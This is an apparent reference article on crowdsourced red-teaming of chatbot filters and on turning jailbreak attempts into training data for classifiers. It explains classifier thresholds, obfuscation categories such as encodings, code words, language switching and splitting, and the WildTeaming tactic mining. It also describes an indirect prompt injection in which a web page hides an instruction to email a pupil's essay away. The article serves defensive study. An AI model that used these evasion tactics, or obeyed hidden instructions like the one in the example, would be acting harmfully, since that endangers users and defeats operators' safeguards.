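# Crowdsourced red-teaming of chatbot content filters and the use of jailbreak attempts as training data

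## How chatbot filters work and why attempts to evade them are useful data

A content filter is any mechanism that stops a chatbot from accepting or answering certain requests. Companies that run chatbots use filters to block things like weapons instructions, help breaking into computers, and abuse aimed at particular groups. Users constantly try to get past these filters, often by disguising or encoding their requests. Some do it for fun, some for pay, and some because they want the forbidden material.

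Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Crowdsourced red-teaming opens that work to many outsiders, including ordinary users, contest entrants, paid crowdworkers and people seeking bounties. The owner records each attempt to get past the filter, whether or not it succeeds. These records can be used to train the next filter and to test whether it is better than the last one.

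### The layers that can block a request

A large chatbot usually has several filters in a row. OpenAI's safety document *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusals trained into the model itself, separate classifiers around the model, and offline detection of abuse. A classifier here is a model that scores how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category, and the system blocks the text if the score exceeds a set threshold.

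Suppose a school runs a chatbot and forbids it to explain how to fold a paper aeroplane. A pupil asks for folding instructions. An input classifier reads only this message and scores it 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is above the school's threshold of 0.5, so the pupil gets a standard notice and the message never reaches the chatbot.

If the pupil rewords the question and the score drops to 0.3, the message goes through to the main model. That model may still refuse, because its developers have given it safety training, a late stage of training that teaches it to decline certain requests. If it starts to answer, an output classifier checks the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a design built at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in which the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will turn out harmful and revises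 its score at every token (a word or piece of a word). The pupil might get the first two folds before the score crosses the threshold and the text stops. Newer systems sometimes use an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the message that produced it.

Sharma and colleagues compare this arrangement to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes and an attack gets through only where the holes line up. The layers vary widely in how much they stop, so counting them is a poor way to judge a system. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time with the company's first classifiers in place. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one family of attacks succeeded 74% of the time against an undefended model. A dedicated guard model blocked almost all of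 these attacks, but five of the six other safeguards left the success rate within the margin of error of no defence.

Another practical advantage of the separate classifier is that operators can update it without retraining the chatbot (*HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, 2026). This makes it a natural place to apply what they learn from evasion attempts.

### Jailbreaks and disguises

A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or structuring a request that gets forbidden content past a chatbot's safeguards. Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next, but a universal jailbreak works on most forbidden questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues explain that universal jailbreaks are more worrying because a non-expert who wants to carry out a complicated process needs reliable answers to many separate questions. A universal jailbreak in effect gives that person a model with no safeguards.

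Many jailbreaks rely on obfuscation, which means disguising the meaning of a request or an answer. The broad kinds are:

- Altered spelling: characters change, but a person can still read the word.
- Code words: an innocent expression stands in for the forbidden one.
- Other languages: the request arrives in a language that the safety training or the filter has seldom covered.
- Encodings: a mechanical rule turns the text into a different string of symbols.
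- Splitting: the request arrives in pieces that look harmless one at a time.

Some filter evasion techniques are older than chatbots. Social media users have long changed their wording to avoid automatic moderation. In *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, Fillies and Paschke (2024) sorted about 70 of these substitute terms into seven classes, from misspellings to emoticons. They then asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, what the terms meant. It got 79.4% right from the term alone, and 98.5% after the researchers supplied an example sentence for each term it had missed.

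On social media that result is good news for moderators. In a chatbot it is also the source of the problem, since a disguise is only useful to an attacker if the model can still understand the request. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, named the mechanism "mismatched generalization". A language model first learns from an enormous and varied body of text, and picks up rare languages, ciphers and odd formats along the way. Its safety training covers a much smaller range. A request in a form that the first stage covered and the second did not can get an answer as if no rule existed. (They also describe a second mechanism, in which the attacker sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. No disguise is needed for that one.)

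An experiment by Wei and colleagues with encoded text supports this explanation. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. GPT-4 answered 3% of them in plain form and 34% when the exchange used a standard encoding. The smaller, less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3% in both cases because it could seldom decode the text.

The same gap can exist between the main model and its filter. A small classifier that cannot decode a message has no basis for giving it a high score, so the message passes to a larger model that decodes it easily. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. But the filter runs on every message, so a large one is expensive. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, for instance, has only 0.6 billion parameters, very few by current standards, to meet tight limits on delay and memory.

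By late 2026, the simplest disguises worked much less well against strong filters. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six current systems that judge whether a request is harmful, and found that translation into Chinese got only 8–14% of normally blocked requests through. Translation now causes more errors in weaker filters. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) translated user requests into five languages and kept everything else identical. The strongest guards' results changed by about one percentage point at most. One guard with 9 billion parameters caught 7.4 percentage points fewer attacks when the request was in Amharic, while several mid-sized guards blocked up to 5 points more harmless steps. These guards check the actions of AI agents (models that operate software tools), so the exact figures may not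 apply to chat filters.

Large models also still have trouble with altered writing. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Chinese characters from their visible parts or from look-alike symbols. Human readers recovered 99% of the altered characters. Across 12 recent models, the alterations raised the share of harmful texts missed by 6.1 percentage points and the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged by 4.7 points.

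Disguising an exchange to evade a filter also gives the attacker worse answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on advanced science questions using two jailbreaks that split requests and disguised answers. The model scored 74.2% without a jailbreak, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. A filter that forces attackers to use clumsier disguises is therefore useful even when it fails to block them, though the gap between the two jailbreak scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

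*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that filters face basic computational limits if they can inspect only a model's inputs and outputs. This theoretical argument is about what filters can guarantee, so only measurement can show how often a given filter fails in practice.

### Two error rates and one threshold

A filter can fail in two directions, so it takes two numbers to describe one. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden content. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that the filter blocks. Take 1,000 invented conversations, 100 of them attempts and 900 harmless, and run one classifier over them at three different thresholds:

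| Threshold | Attempts that pass the classifier | Attempts that obtain forbidden content | Attack success rate | Harmless conversations blocked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 40% | 9 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 26 | 20 | 20% | 27 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 11 | 8 | 8% | 90 | 10% |

Lowering the same classifier's threshold from 0.9 to 0.2 cuts the attack success rate to a fifth and multiplies the number of wrongly blocked conversations by ten. The second and third columns differ because the model may still refuse an attack that passes the filter, or give a useless answer. This is why *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* warns against treating block rates as attack success rates.

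A tenth of the conversations in the invented sample are attempts, which makes the filter look better than it would if attempts were rarer. If only one conversation in a thousand were an attempt, the classifier at the middle threshold would block about 30 harmless conversations for every attempt in the traffic, and it would still miss a quarter of the attempts. Operators therefore tend to begin by deciding how many harmless conversations they are willing to block. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for their main classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how well the classifiers resisted attacks. They could accept far more false alarms from a first-stage classifier that used little compute, because its flags only triggered a second check. In one of their systems, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic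 on to that check.

A false-positive rate means little without a description of the harmless conversations used to measure it. Li and colleagues found that the strictest system in their comparison, a commercial judge named Jev, flagged 27% of harmless requests, against 9–17% for general-purpose language models doing the same job. Those rates are far higher than 0.1%, but the harmless requests came from a benchmark that deliberately pairs each harmful request with an innocent one on a similar subject, and "flagged" included sending a request to a human reviewer. The rates would presumably be much lower on everyday conversation.

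Moving the threshold can lower one error rate only by raising the other. To lower both, a developer has to change the scores so that more evasion attempts fall above the threshold and more harmless conversations fall below it. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor both in handling unsafe requests and in avoiding needless refusals. That improvement was in the model's own behaviour rather than in a separate classifier, but the same two error rates apply to each.

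### What an attempt reveals

Better scores generally come from better training examples. Written rules also help. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard classifies text by reasoning from a policy the operator writes. But OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still outperform it.

A classifier that already scores plainly abusive messages at 0.99 will learn little from another thousand of them in its training set. It learns more from a successful evasion, which is a text that it scored at, say, 0.2 but that a person can see belongs above the threshold. Such a text shows where the classifier's boundary between allowed and forbidden is wrong. Random samples of harmful text would seldom reveal these errors, but attackers look for them on purpose and adjust their attempts after every failure.

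Failed attempts are also useful. An attempt that scored just over the threshold shows where the filter nearly failed, and any attempt that a filter has learned to stop can serve as a regression test, a check that an old fault has not come back. OpenAI reruns the jailbreaks from its earlier testing periods against new models for this purpose.

Jailbreak attempts alone provide little information about which messages a filter should allow. If every encoded message in the training set is harmful, the classifier may learn to block all encoded messages. But people also disguise their language for good reasons. Fillies and Paschke mention online sex education, where plain words can trigger a platform's filter. Some developers therefore collect harmful and harmless examples together. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs each kind of disguise with a harmless look-alike, such as a question from someone learning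 Swahili, and HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers obfuscated both harmful and harmless training texts.

### Build it, Break it, Fix it

Researchers at Facebook tested the value of attack data three years before ChatGPT was released. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) first trained a classifier for offensive language on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They then asked crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. Workers could earn up to five points, with two tries at each, but the points did not affect their pay.

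After collecting 1,000 messages that got past the classifier, the researchers retrained it on them and opened a second round, then a third. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest retrained one. The average score fell from 4.56 points to 2.56 and then to 1.6. The share of submitted messages that got through fell from 74% in the first round to 18% in the third.

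For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages with no classifier to beat, and the researchers trained a second set of classifiers on those. The table below gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged messages that are offensive) with recall (the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags). A perfect score is 100.

| Classifier | Attack messages | Ordinary offensive messages | Wikipedia comments |
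|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 68.1 | 83.4 |
| Retrained with ordinary offensive messages | 41.8 | 88.0 | 82.1 |
| Retrained with attack messages | 67.6 | 83.7 | 78.0 |

The original classifier scored zero by design, since every attack message had already beaten it. Both retrained classifiers had the same amount of new data, so the gap between 41.8 and 67.6 comes from the kind of data. About 18% of the ordinary offensive messages contained a word from a list of obscenities, compared with 2.6% of the attack messages in the first round and 1.2% in the third. Attackers turned instead to negation, figures of speech and remarks that are offensive only to someone who knows the relevant facts about the world.

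The classifier seems to have learned something beyond the particular messages it had seen. After retraining on only the first round of attacks, it scored 32.1 on third-round attacks, compared with 13.7 for a classifier trained on all three batches of ordinary offensive messages.

There are two reasons for restraint. First, the final classifier still missed half of the third-round test messages, even though workers had written them to beat an earlier version. Second, workers made new attacks on the final version only in an extra round, where they wrote replies within a conversation. The average score in that round went back up to 2.89 despite three rounds of repairs, because a reply that is innocent by itself can be cruel as an answer to what came before.

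The other reason is in the last column of the table. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, recall rose from 82% to 86%, but precision fell from 85% to 71%. Since about one comment in ten was offensive, the share of harmless comments wrongly flagged rose from roughly 1.5% to between 3% and 4%. The researchers also readjusted the cut-off after each retraining, so part of the change may be due to a lower threshold rather than a worse classifier.

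### ChatGPT's first week

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and members of the public began trying to break its restrictions without being asked. A post written within a week of the release, preserved in AI Incident Database's *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022), reports that people succeeded in less than a day. Users published their methods for anyone to copy, and the post's author collected and retested some of them. At least one that had worked on 4 December had already stopped working, but several others still worked.

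Sites for sharing jailbreaks followed, and by April 2023 Wei and colleagues could take the most popular entries from one site and test them on the leading models. One role-play method got GPT-4 to answer 75% of their 32 harmful requests. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused every request that came with a role-play method, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it specifically against harmful role play. Other approaches still worked on Claude, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 methods tested got an answer.

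## Collecting attempts from ordinary users' conversations

Many of the people who broke ChatGPT's restrictions in its first week posted their methods online. Other users make their attempts in private, and the only record is in the provider's conversation logs. The provider can use these logs without recruiting anyone. They also show what real users try, which may differ from what a paid tester would think of.

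Harmful messages are rare in this traffic, though. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI built the classifier behind its moderation service, which scores text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Of the user prompts they sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm (about 1 in 2,500) and 0.017% contained hateful threats (about 1 in 5,900). Only some of those would be attempts to evade a filter.

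### Sampling what the classifier is unsure about

OpenAI's answer was active learning, in which the current version of a model helps choose the examples that people label next. The team first drew a large random sample of production traffic (messages from real use of OpenAI's models), masked personal details, and scored every message with the latest classifier. They then chose messages for labelling in three ways at once:

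- Some came at random, so that part of the data kept the same mix as real traffic.
- Some came from the messages that scored above a set threshold in a category, since these were likely to be harmful.
- Some came from the messages that scored closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

Finally, the team combined these choices and reweighted them using metadata (information about a message other than its text). Each group's weight grew with the square root of its size, so a group 100 times as large as another got only about ten times the weight. This kept the biggest groups from dominating.

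Markov and colleagues compared this method with purely random sampling over three rounds. Both versions started from 6,000 labelled public examples. In each round, the current classifier scored 500,000 production messages, and the researchers picked about 2,000 for labelling. About 40% of the actively chosen messages were harmful, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. At the rates they report, 2,000 random messages would include about two on self-harm and probably no hateful threats, while 2,000 actively chosen messages would include about 37 on self-harm and 13 hateful threats. Active selection also improved the classifier more in every category.

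Public datasets were a poor substitute for live traffic as training data. The researchers tested their classifiers on production messages, using a score that combines precision and recall across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on public and synthetic text scored 0.086 on self-harm and 0.551 on hateful content. Adding 60,000 labelled production messages to the training data raised those scores to 0.621 and 0.843.

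Active learning still depends on the scores of the classifier it is meant to improve. If a disguise lowers a message's score from 0.97 to 0.5, the message falls in the range that uncertainty sampling selects. Both targeted searches miss a message whose disguise lowers its score to 0.02, and only the random part of the sample can include it. If one message in 10,000 were such an attempt and labellers read 700 random messages per round, they would come across one about every 14 rounds. This method therefore mostly collects attempts that the classifier already partly recognises. OpenAI's 2022 classifier remained weak on typing errors and deliberately altered text, and only about 5% of its training examples were in languages other than English.

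People still have to label each chosen message. OpenAI gave its labellers detailed instructions and held regular sessions on borderline cases. Random checks of their work were of little use, because about 97% of random traffic was harmless, and a labeller who marked everything as safe would have agreed with the auditor almost every time. For each category, the auditors instead checked ten messages that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%.

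The team also used classifiers to look for wrong labels. They split the training data in two, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. Where a model's prediction differed from the existing label, the team added the message to a list of suspected errors. If auditors found that more than 30% of a sample from this list had wrong labels, labellers relabelled the whole list.

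### Following users after a block

A well-disguised attempt often comes soon after a clumsy one. In the earlier school example, the pupil's reworded question scored only 0.3. Searching for high or uncertain scores could easily miss such a message, but searching what each user sent after a block would find it. The blocked message would also help a reviewer understand what the reworded one meant.

Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues did this kind of search on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026). Roblox messages go to other players rather than to a chatbot, but users still have to get their words past an automatic filter. Roblox offers no way to download its chat, so the researchers recorded 336 hours of public play in four games and used text-recognition software to extract about 2 million messages from 105,214 users. Roblox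 replaces text its filter blocks with hash signs, and the researchers found this masking in 88,273 messages, or about 4%.

Kaushik and colleagues read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages the filter had repeatedly masked, to see what they did next. They stopped when additional users revealed no new techniques. Six techniques recurred, and the most common in the messages they reviewed was splitting a blocked message into several short ones. Users also altered spellings, used code words, swapped letters for look-alike digits or symbols, and restated the blocked content in another order or form. The sixth technique was probing, or trying one variant after another to learn what the filter allowed.

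Splitting and probing are hard to see in a single message, so Kaushik and colleagues recommend that Roblox judge a stretch of conversation at a time. Because doing this for everyone could cost too much, they suggest saving the slower, more capable checks for users whose messages the filter has already masked many times. That should cover much of the problem, because a small group of users accounted for most of the masked messages.

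The same concentration is a risk in training data, because a classifier trained mostly on examples from a few persistent people may learn little beyond their habits. The researchers guarded against this in their review by choosing users from all four games and from groups with different rates of masking.

The study can't show how common evasion is after a block, since the researchers chose people whose messages the filter had masked many times. Some apparent disguises may also be children's spelling mistakes or errors in the text recognition. Rephrasing a blocked message isn't always evasion either, since people often reword an innocent question that triggered the filter. A human reviewer has to separate evasion from innocent rephrasing. Both are useful for training the classifier, because they provide examples of messages it missed and messages it should have allowed.

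Some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, a help page for a policy that took effect in June 2026, gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. A filter that checks each request separately may miss the attack, but the provider can spot the near-duplicates by comparing requests. Anthropic says its classifiers need stored prompts and answers to find such patterns.

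### From raw messages to 5,700 tactics

A search of the logs can return thousands of attempts, many of which apply the same trick to different subjects. To find out which tricks are new, a provider has to separate the method from the request and then group similar methods together. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), by researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and two other universities, shows how to do this with public data. The team used WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two collections of real chatbot conversations whose users had no instructions to attack anything. It worked in five steps:

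1. The researchers took conversations with a single user message and kept those in which OpenAI's moderation service had flagged either the message or the answer.
2. They sent each remaining message to a small model with light safety training and kept the messages that drew a harmful answer, as judged by another classifier. This was meant to remove direct requests that involved no trick. About 16,850 messages were left.
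3. They read about 200 of these themselves and defined 35 tactics.
4. GPT-4 reduced each message to its underlying request and listed the tactics around it, writing a definition for any that were new. This produced 105,438 entries.
5. Software compared the definitions by meaning and grouped similar ones, which left 5,688 clusters.

The researchers grouped definitions rather than names because GPT-4 sometimes gave the same tactic very different names. The number of clusters depends on how similar two definitions had to be to count as one, so it is better evidence of variety than of how many separate tactics users invented.

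Messages from the logs combined 6.3 tactics on average, while those in three public datasets for safety training combined about two. *WildTeaming at Scale* also compares its 5,688 clusters with the 66 to 84 found in those datasets. That comparison exaggerates the difference, since the team examined only 500 messages from each dataset and nearly 17,000 from the logs.

The first step also missed attempts whose disguise kept the moderation service from flagging either the message or the answer. And because the team used only conversations with one user message, it could not find requests split across several messages, the most common habit in the Roblox study.

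To make new attacks, the researchers then took a plain harmful request, drew several tactics from the pool, and had a language model rewrite the request using them. Two small classifiers filtered out rewrites that had drifted off the subject or were no longer harmful.

On 159 test requests, WildTeaming got past GPT-4's safety training 79.9% of the time, compared with 78.6% for PAIR, an established automatic method in which one model keeps revising an attack on another. The difference was larger when the researchers measured variety, which matters for training data because many versions of one attack mostly reveal the same weakness. They gave each method 30 tries per request and measured how often it found one, two, three, four or five clearly different successful attacks. The average over those five targets was 60.1% for WildTeaming and 44.9% for PAIR.

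### WildJailbreak and its harmless look-alikes

The same team used these tactics to build WildJailbreak, a public training set of about 262,000 pairs of queries and answers. It has four parts, where "adversarial" means that a query uses jailbreak tactics:

| Part | Pairs | Query | Answer the model should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | A direct request for forbidden content | Refusal |
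| Plain harmless | 50,050 | An innocent question with similar words or a sensitive subject | Helpful answer |
| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | A harmful request rewritten with two to seven tactics | Refusal |
| Adversarial harmless | 78,706 | A harmless request made to look like a jailbreak | Helpful answer |

Language models wrote the queries and the answers, so the set passes on users' tactics without publishing their conversations.

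The harmless parts are meant to stop a model from refusing everything written in the style of a jailbreak. The same risk arises when every encoded message in a training set is harmful. *WildTeaming at Scale* measures how serious this problem can be. The researchers trained versions of Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on general examples plus different parts of WildJailbreak. All figures in the table are percentages, and lower is better.

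| Parts of WildJailbreak used | Plain harmful requests answered | WildJailbreak test attacks that succeeded | Outside jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| All four | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |
| Harmful only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 54.4 |
| Plain only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| Adversarial only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |

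The model trained only on harmful examples blocked almost every test attack, but it also refused more than half of the harmless queries that looked like jailbreaks. Adding harmless examples cut those refusals to 1.6%. This excessive refusal would have been easy to overlook in a test of ordinary harmless questions containing alarming words. The harmful-only model refused 10% of those, only slightly more than the 8.8% refused by the model trained on all the data.

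The harmless examples also seem to have improved security. Attacks from an outside collection of jailbreak templates succeeded 36.7% of the time against the model trained only on harmful examples and 14% of the time against the model trained on all four parts. This may be because the look-alikes trained the model to respond to the request itself instead of its style.

Training on only plain or only adversarial examples left the model vulnerable to the other kind of request. A model trained only on plain requests still complied with 57.5% of the test attacks, and one trained only on adversarial requests answered 20.8% of plain harmful ones. Training on the whole set had little effect on general ability, with one standard score falling from 75.9 to 74.6 and another rising from 5.84 to 6.29. As few as 2,000 examples made a clear difference, but it took up to 60,000 for the model to respond properly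 more than 95% of the time.

The 1.7% figure is too favorable because the test attacks came from the same process as the training attacks. The 14% figure for outside jailbreaks better indicates how such a model would perform in use. The experiment trained the chatbot itself to refuse rather than training a separate classifier, but either kind of model could learn from style alone.

### What users agree to

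Outside researchers can work with public collections, but a provider that wants current attempts needs its own customers' conversations, and some customers have opted out of having theirs used for training. Anthropic's terms allow it to train on conversations that its safety systems flag, even if the customer has opted out. Terms vary by company and change often, so these details apply only to Anthropic.

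An early 2025 version of Anthropic's privacy policy already included this exception, promising not to train on users' chats unless "your conversations are flagged for Trust & Safety review" or another exception applied. That August, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that people on its Free, Pro and Max plans could choose whether the company used their chats to improve its models. In *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, Wheeler (2025), who works for the monitoring project Open Terms Archive, described this as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic could now train on chats unless users turned the setting off, whereas previously they had to turn it on. The change took effect on 8 October 2025, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, and users still had no control over the use of flagged chats.

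If Anthropic's systems flag a conversation for safety review, the company "will use Inputs and Outputs for model improvement" even when the user has opted out. This wording has been in force since July 2026 and is reproduced by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. The stated purposes are detecting harmful content, enforcing Anthropic's policies and advancing AI safety research. This is broader than the explanation on Anthropic's help page, *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), which mentions "training models for use by our Safeguards team" (the group that enforces its usage rules).

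Under the same policy, Anthropic separates flagged text from the user's ID before training its internal safety models on it. The company may link the two again to enforce its rules against the user. It keeps flagged messages and answers for up to two years, and their safety classifier scores for up to seven. If users allow training, it keeps their chats for five years.

Business customers have separate terms, and some had agreements under which Anthropic stored none of their data. In June 2026 the company began requiring these customers to let it store their data for 30 days if they wanted to use its Mythos-class models, which include Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said its staff could read a conversation only if a system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would read these conversations, using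 software that prevented copying and logged every access.

Anthropic later softened this requirement. In September, TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reported that automated monitoring would run in customers' own cloud systems. By 23 November, enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers, according to Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026). A provider can evidently look for misuse without holding all the text, but it would presumably collect fewer attempts for training.

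The main privacy objection is that the company decides which conversations count as flagged. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* argues that this greatly reduces the practical value of opting out. Classifiers make mistakes, so some people who lose their opt-out will have done nothing wrong. Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag 1,000 of every million harmless conversations.

Active learning can make this worse because it selects borderline messages. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, nearly 60% of the messages it selected for labelling were harmless. A disproportionate share of such harmless messages probably come from people writing about self-harm, sex or abuse for good reasons, and these may be the users who would most object to a stranger reading their words. Removing user IDs helps, but it leaves in any name or employer that the user typed into the chat.

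When asking users to share chats voluntarily, Anthropic argues that shared conversations make its detection systems "more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations". The argument applies even more strongly to flagged chats, because they include the false alarms a classifier needs as examples to stop making them. The exception for flagged chats also prevents anyone planning an attack from keeping their attempts out of the training data by changing one setting.

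A provider could extract tactics from users' chats, as WildTeaming did, then train on new machine-written examples and delete the original chats sooner. A person or a model would still have to read those chats first. Deleting them would also remove the real attempts the provider needs to test its next filter.

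## Collecting attempts through paid crowdworkers and public contests

A provider can pay people to attack its models instead of searching its own logs for attacks. These people know that someone will keep and study what they write, and most of it consists of attempts. The organiser also chooses the target, so it can collect attacks on a model before its public release. But people who attack for money tend to do whatever the rules reward, so the design of the task strongly affects the data.

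### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks on its experimental chat models from 324 crowdworkers in the United States between November 2021 and June 2022. Anthropic asked the workers to hold an open-ended conversation with an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". It suggested some topics but required none, and asked workers to be creative, keep to one subject per conversation and avoid obvious profanity. After each message, the worker saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

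Showing two answers gave workers two chances per message to get a harmful one. Workers also marked which answer was worse, and Anthropic used these comparisons to train a second model to score how harmless an answer was. In one of the systems under attack, the chat model wrote 16 answers and the worker saw only the two scored as most harmless. This is close to an output filter, and workers found this system the hardest to attack at every model size tested. Ganguli and colleagues thought this was partly because its answers were evasive.

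Most workers came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic paid $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. This flat rate rewarded speed, and some workers found a template for requesting insults and repeatedly filled it in with new words. About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks.

The data also had gaps that more attacks of the same kind would not have filled. No crowdworker tried to get malicious code, perhaps because the instructions never mentioned it. Anthropic's staff got harmful answers in informal tests by asking a model to play a malevolent character, but the crowdworkers' data contained no successful attacks of this type. Within a year, role play was one of the most popular ways to attack ChatGPT.

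Anthropic then checked whether people agreed on what counted as a success. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 conversations, and the researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The attacker and the reviewers together reached 0.32 on the five-point scale. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised this to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's rating raised it to 0.55. A classifier trained on such labels would learn from many examples that another person would have labelled differently. Some attacks also needed an expert to judge them. When a worker asked how to make a weapon or a drug, Anthropic could not know whether the worker could tell a correct answer from a useless one.

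Anthropic published the attacks in August 2022, partly so that others could build classifiers for harmful text. Few outsiders could have afforded to collect them. Payments to crowdworkers were at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack, and engineering and computing raised the total cost at least tenfold. The main argument against publishing was that someone could use the same data to train a deliberately harmful model. Anthropic removed conversations that appeared to contain personal details and kept the scoring model to itself. Ganguli and colleagues say that they decided to publish largely on their own and would have preferred to discuss the decision in a neutral forum.

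### Protecting the people who write and read attacks

Anthropic treated reviewing attacks as riskier than writing them, because attackers choose their subject while reviewers have to read what other people wrote. It gave the reviewing only to a small group from Upwork, a platform for freelancers. It paid them at least $20 an hour rather than per conversation, because quotas can add to the stress of reading disturbing material. The reviewers had a chat channel with each other and the research staff, and they could preview each conversation and skip it.

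Anthropic warned attackers about what they might see and advised them to stay within their own tolerance. It also encouraged them to take breaks and to alternate the work with milder tasks.

In an optional survey, reviewers rated how the work made them feel on a scale from 0 to 4. The averages were 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 for "afraid" and 1.73 for "attentive". These results are encouraging but limited, because only 15 people gave the 49 responses, and anyone who found the work distressing could have left without filling in the survey.

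Some organisers can choose a task without distressing content. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft contest in which the usual goal was to make an email assistant send a message containing the word "confirmation". The rules banned violent and offensive entries. Developers of a filter against abuse cannot do this, because someone has to write or read examples of abuse.

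### When the user is the victim

The Microsoft contest was about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out, an indirect prompt injection is an attack on the user.

Suppose the school's chatbot can now read web pages and send email. A pupil asks for a summary of a page about birds, in which the page's owner has hidden an instruction to send the pupil's essay to an outside address. The pupil's request is allowed, and the hidden instruction may contain nothing forbidden either, since the pupil could have given it for a good reason. It is an attack because of who wrote it and where the chatbot found it.

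This makes the filter's job different. A chatbot filter can often recognise a request for weapons instructions from the text alone. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that Microsoft's own text classifier, made for spotting prompt injections, caught only 60–68% of the first-phase attacks that had triggered an email, because ordinary business email is also full of instructions. A language model that read the email with instructions to look for injections caught 99.4%. (On 1,000 real business emails the classifier raised no false alarms and the language model flagged 5%, so part of the gap may come from a stricter threshold.)

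People attacking chatbots and people attacking AI agents both keep rewording until something works, and they use many of the same disguises. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) sorted the attempts from a large contest by tactic. Attempts that used encoding or similar obfuscation succeeded 3.4% of the time, about the same as the 3.2% for all attempts, and those that switched languages succeeded 1.9% of the time. Simple disguises gave little advantage against those models, much as they had become less effective against strong chatbot filters.

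In the Microsoft contest, emails bland enough to get past the filters were often too bland to control the assistant, which parallels the finding that disguised jailbreaks get worse answers. About 19% of the emails that the filters detected had made the assistant call its email tool, compared with only 4% of those that went undetected.

### Choosing the targets

Participants have attacked agents in three large contests, two of them run by Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh. Gray Swan's earlier contest, in September and October 2024, targeted chatbots. By its own count, 631 participants made 100,000 attempts on 25 models for $40,000 in prizes. Its first agent contest followed in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. The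 Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which Dziemian and colleagues analysed, lasted three weeks, and its results appeared in March 2026.

| | Gray Swan's 2025 contest | LLMail-Inject | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 839 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 461,640 | 271,588 |
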